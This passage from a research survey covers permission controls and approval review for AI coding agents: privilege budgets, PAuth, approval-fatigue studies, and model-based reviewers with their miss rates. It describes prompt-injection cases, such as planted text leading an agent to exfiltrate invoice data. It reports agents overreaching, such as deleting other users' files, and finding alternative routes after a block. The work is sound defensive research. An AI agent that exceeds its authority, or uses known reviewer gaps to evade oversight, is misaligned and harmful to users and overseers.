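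The agent has a budget that holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Each additional permission uses units in proportion to its power and the minutes it is held. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws every additional permission. The agent therefore cannot use more than 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in any hour, unless the owner adds more. This limit holds even if the model ignores how many units each permission uses, but only if every credential the agent can use passes through the system. Parkinson and colleagues consider that their most demanding assumption, because servers often keep their own tokens.

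These figures come from an illustrative simulation, and the researchers have not tested the full design on agents. Their October experiment tested one part of it, whether a model chooses tools differently when it can see each tool's cost. Parkinson and colleagues added a privilege class and a cost to each tool's description, but did not charge the agent or block any tool.

For Qwen3.5-397B, over-privileged choices by the original definition fell from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent of scenarios, but the share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8 to 21.5 per cent, because the model mostly tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised that share to 51.1 per cent, the best result for that model. Prices may improve an agent's choices, but they do not replace a limit that the agent cannot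 exceed.

### AgenTRIM and PAuth

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows the tool list as a task proceeds, so that only certain tools are visible to the model at each step. In the tracker example, this could hide the commenting tool while the agent is still reading. Limiting the tool list alone cannot allow a comment on issue 12 while blocking one on issue 13.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which makes that distinction at the server. The user signs the text of the task, and every server involved receives a copy. Each server uses a language model to translate the task into simple code, and a conventional program then uses that code to derive the exact calls the server should expect.

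In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else.

The researchers built a benchmark on top of AgentDojo, with 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls that departed from the user's request. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and stopped each of the 634 calls to ask the user about it. They also report that four language models made no translation errors on the AgentDojo cases. Each server needs one successful translation per task, and the later checks do not use a language model.

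The test does not cover ambiguous tasks, because the researchers assume that the user's request is clear and that the user has reviewed it carefully. A server cannot predict text that a model will write, so PAuth asks the user to approve any call that contains it. If the agent drafts the comment on issue 12, the developer would still see a prompt. Each server also receives the full text of the task, and a server that has not adopted PAuth does not enforce its limits.

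AgenTRIM can filter the tool list without every service making such a change. PAuth requires more of servers, but it can reject a wrong amount or recipient even if an attacker completely controls the agent.

### When the request is ambiguous

The main objection to these systems is that a limit derived from ordinary language depends on the system interpreting that language correctly. "Fix the bug in issue 12" does not specify which files the agent may change, and part of the answer is in an issue that a stranger wrote. Interpreting the request too narrowly blocks a necessary edit, while interpreting it too broadly gives the agent more permissions that an attacker could exploit through text planted in the issue.

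Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. Even if a user clearly asks to transfer $100 to Bob, an ordinary OAuth permission lets the agent transfer any amount to anyone. They are right that clearer language would not fix OAuth, but a server that derives its limits from language still has to interpret that language. They suggest that the agent restate an unclear task and ask the user to confirm it.

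They also argue that most translation errors would lead to an extra question for the user instead of an unauthorised call, because PAuth asks the user about any unexpected call. This is plausible when the translation omits a step. But the user would not be asked if the server chose the wrong one of two people named Bob, because the mistaken payment would match the expected call.

Li and colleagues accept that the first interpretation will sometimes be too narrow, so ToolFence can review and add missing permissions. Without these additions, task completion under attack on ASB fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent, below the 40.1 per cent that the agent achieved with no defence. However, the researchers acknowledge that during long attacks the reviewing model sometimes approved broader permissions than the task required.

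PORTICO relies on a written contract instead of interpreting the request, so the contract's author has to anticipate what the task will need. Santos-Grueiro argues that an overly narrow contract at least fails visibly, because the agent leaves the task unfinished, whereas excess permissions can go unnoticed. In an additional set of 42 runs on real code repositories, PORTICO completed 31, while a version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts had withdrawn a permission too early or offered no way to renew it.

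Elastic least privilege relies on the owner's outer limit instead of interpreting each request. If the agent needs a permission within that limit but lacks the budget for it, the system asks the owner. The agent can still acquire permissions the task does not need if its budget covers them.

These replies work best when the request specifies the values that matter, as a request to pay a named person does. They are weaker for many coding tasks, because a developer who asks for a bug fix also asks the agent to work out which files to change.

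## Whether people can review fine-grained requests

When a system cannot tell from a request what the task allows, it usually asks the user. Narrow permissions therefore often depend on how well people answer, and one argument against fine granularity is that they answer badly. It has three premises:

- Smaller units of permission produce more prompts.
- More prompts reduce the attention people give to each one.
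- Approval without attention protects nobody.

If all three are true, replacing one approval for the tracker server with separate approvals for its tools and arguments takes more of the developer's time and adds no safety. OpenAI used a version of this argument against asking again whenever a project's configuration changes.

### Do smaller units produce more prompts?

Fine-grained permissions produce many prompts if the client asks about everything the user has not yet approved and the agent's needs keep changing, as they do in coding. But a narrow grant that covers the agent's usual work produces few prompts, and a tool that the client hides from the model produces none.

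Frequent prompts can also lead users to write broader rules, so a client that offers fine-grained permissions can still end up with coarse ones. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. (It is unclear whether these two shares refer to all active users or only to those with a rule.) A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with `python`.

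Many users nevertheless want narrower limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 56.1 per cent wanted finer controls. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them all the time. The first premise is therefore plausible for permissions that users grant one prompt at a time, but not for limits they set in advance.

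### Where the 93 per cent figure comes from

Much of the literature on approval fatigue cites the same statistic, that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues trace it to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic post by John Hughes dated 25 March 2026. The post gives the figure in one sentence, with no sample size, period or method. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97 per cent, again without describing the sample.

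Neither figure shows that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10, along with 60 harmless requests that don't suit the task, while a careless user might approve all 10 and refuse 70 harmless ones. Both would approve 930 requests, or 93 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. In a snapshot of internal use that Trębacz and colleagues published, OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 per cent, which is a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

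To support its interpretation, Anthropic notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This shows that people don't approve everything they see. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they miss. To measure that, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous.

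### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

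The decline supports the second premise, but fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised the timing of the dangerous prompt, so the testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways. The company published the results to support making its automatic reviewer the default.

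Surveys of developers also find widespread inattention, though they rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

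Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61 per cent compared with 67 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70 per cent compared with 43 per cent). Wu and colleagues still found this association after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents.

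In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely than others, so their attention depended on the type of request.

Some users watch the agent's work instead of reviewing its permission prompts. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is gradually going wrong, but it comes too late if a single call deletes a database.

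An experiment with people from outside the software industry casts doubt on the idea that people pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided on every action, while another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

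The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. Its members approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Eighteen prompts are too few to reproduce the fatigue of a day's coding, and Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group instead of at random. Still, the result shows that reducing prompts does not by itself make people more careful with the prompts that remain.

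### Does inattentive approval protect anybody?

The third premise is too strong. The 143 testers who refused the dangerous command could do so only because a prompt appeared. Under a grant broad enough to cover the command, it would have run without a prompt. A prompt that stops one dangerous command in seven is poor protection, but it is better than none if users don't rely on it. They may well rely on it. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all the designs, even though some designs blocked more than others.

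Even if the premise were true, it would undermine only protections that depend on the developer's attention. Hiding the tracker's delete tool, or using a token that cannot delete, works even if the developer answers prompts carelessly. The argument is therefore a good reason to ask fewer questions, but not to grant broader permissions.

### What must a prompt show?

Uninformed consent was a problem on phones before it was a problem with agents. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied the screens that listed an Android app's permissions before installation. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), they found that few users paid attention to the screens or understood them. Android later moved requests for sensitive resources to the moment when an app needs them, which gives users more context.

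Agent clients already ask for permission when an action needs it, but their requests are harder to judge than those on a phone. A phone permission covers a known resource such as the camera, whereas an agent may ask to run a command it has just written. The user has to work out both what the command will do and whether it fits the task.

Sometimes even a careful reader cannot tell from a request alone whether to approve it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary, so the request is wrong only because of where the file's contents came from.

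The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
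| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than a developer would normally meet, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert. Even with the best prompt, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

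For consent to be informed, the prompt should show the exact call, the limit the user originally set, the source of any data that would leave the machine, and the likely effect. Salerno and colleagues would also have it show whether and how the user can undo the action. If the approval covers more than one call, the user also needs to know what else it covers and when it ends. Parkinson and colleagues argue that the system should build its explanation from facts it has recorded itself, because planted text can influence the agent's explanation.

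The likely effect is the hardest of these to supply. The same command to clear old build files can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on the tools installed there. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does, and gives the record to a language model to review. Models given only the command's text tended to block it both where it was dangerous and where it was harmless. Giving them the recorded effects reduced both the harm and the unnecessary blocks. A person would need the same information, since the command's text is identical in both cases.

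Prompts this detailed take time to review. In the Codex snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. At 33 seconds each, they would take a user more than six and a half hours.

### Fewer prompts without wider grants

Clients can save that time in several ways, each of which leaves a different risk:

| Method | When the user still sees a prompt | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Session approval | In the next session, or for anything outside the grant | Misuse within the grant during the session |
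| Saved narrow rule | For anything the rule doesn't cover | The rule outlasts the task, or the user writes it too broadly |
| Asking only on change | When a server's or tool's definition changes | Misuse of a tool that has not changed |
| Sandbox in place of prompts | When an action needs to leave the sandbox | Harm inside the sandbox or through permitted services |
| Review by a model | When the model refuses a call or cannot decide | The model's mistakes |

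In Copilot sessions, VS Code's approval prompt lets a user grant a narrow approval, such as one for a command prefix, either for the session or permanently. Users can therefore make an approval last longer without making it broader. Microsoft also keeps approvals on a remote machine separate from local ones, so a rule saved on the developer's laptop does not apply on a server.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a way to reuse an approval until a request becomes more sensitive. In its example, the user lets an agent search a project's sales folder, and the system allows later reads in that folder without another prompt. It prompts the user again when the agent tries to open a file that holds secrets, and it blocks an attempt to email a private key to an outsider.

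A client should not create such rules merely because a user keeps clicking "allow". Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a lasting preference. A system that learned from those clicks could permanently allow actions that the user approved without much thought.

Of the measures with published figures, sandboxing removes the most prompts. In the Codex snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox and needed no review. But calls to MCP servers outside the sandbox still need review by a rule, a person or a model.

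### Models as reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model takes over most of the user's approvals. The client first applies the user's permission rules, except allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as those for Python. It also allows read-only tools and edits inside the project. The model classifies the remaining calls as allowed or blocked. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, which could sway its decision. If it blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the client goes back to prompting the user for approval.

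Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283 it is the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and a repository cannot switch it on through its own settings.

Codex's Auto-review examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. It refused seven of the 720 requests in the snapshot. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user saw three questions instead of 720. VS Code's Assisted permissions has a model judge each tool call and asks the user about any call the model does not approve. Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes but gives no error rate.

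The vendors' tests and an independent one produced very different results. In the last three rows, an arrow shows the change after researchers added the missing limits to the user's request:

| Reviewer | Test | Bad actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
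| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | Ambiguous requests | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex 0.164.0 | Ambiguous requests | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | Ambiguous requests | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

In Claude Code's March figures, a quick first check alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overreach but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. Adding a slower second check of the calls it flagged cut the unnecessary blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

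In the August test, few testers seemed to review commands that carefully. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. The classifier's performance also stayed steady throughout a session.

Another test in the August article is weaker evidence for the classifier. None of 720 planted-text attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the safeguards off, only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, which left the classifier little to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03 per cent with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review.

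The rows on ambiguous requests come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses the benchmark from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's requests deliberately leave the agent's authority unclear. For example, one asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the reviewers often let it delete other people's.

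These rates do not estimate how often the reviewers fail in ordinary work. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the benchmark's limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output, so the reviewing model could not have known it. Using a stronger model did not reliably help, but stating the limit did. When the agents reran the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took those limits from the benchmark's answers, and real users may state theirs incompletely.

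A user who knows whose files they meant has information that the reviewing model lacks. Including it in the original request is more useful than giving it in answers to later prompts, because it can then guide both the agent and the reviewer. Limits that a system derives automatically from the request also depend on this information.

### Which decisions suit an administrator?

Users are best placed to decide questions that depend on the task, such as whether the agent should post a particular comment or delete particular files, because an administrator cannot know the answers in advance. An administrator is better placed to set rules that should hold for every task, because one person can consider each rule once, without a deadline, instead of every developer deciding it repeatedly.

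In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent said they would never give it full administrator rights on the machine. Yet 21 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved requests to read secrets without close review. The two samples differ, but a rule that always denies access would follow the first group's stated wishes more reliably than a prompt that some people approve without reading carefully.

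Vendors already support this division to some extent. Anthropic lets organisations turn off auto mode or add rules that its classifier should never override, even when a user asks for the action. In VS Code, an organisation can block particular permission levels and require manual approval for particular tools. Elastic least privilege, a design by Parkinson and colleagues, also divides decisions between the organisation and the agent's owner.

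Administrators can also specify for the reviewing model which code repositories, storage and internal services belong to the organisation. By default, auto mode trusts only the repository the user is working in. A developer may not know whether a particular storage account is the company's, and would otherwise have to guess at each request to send data there.
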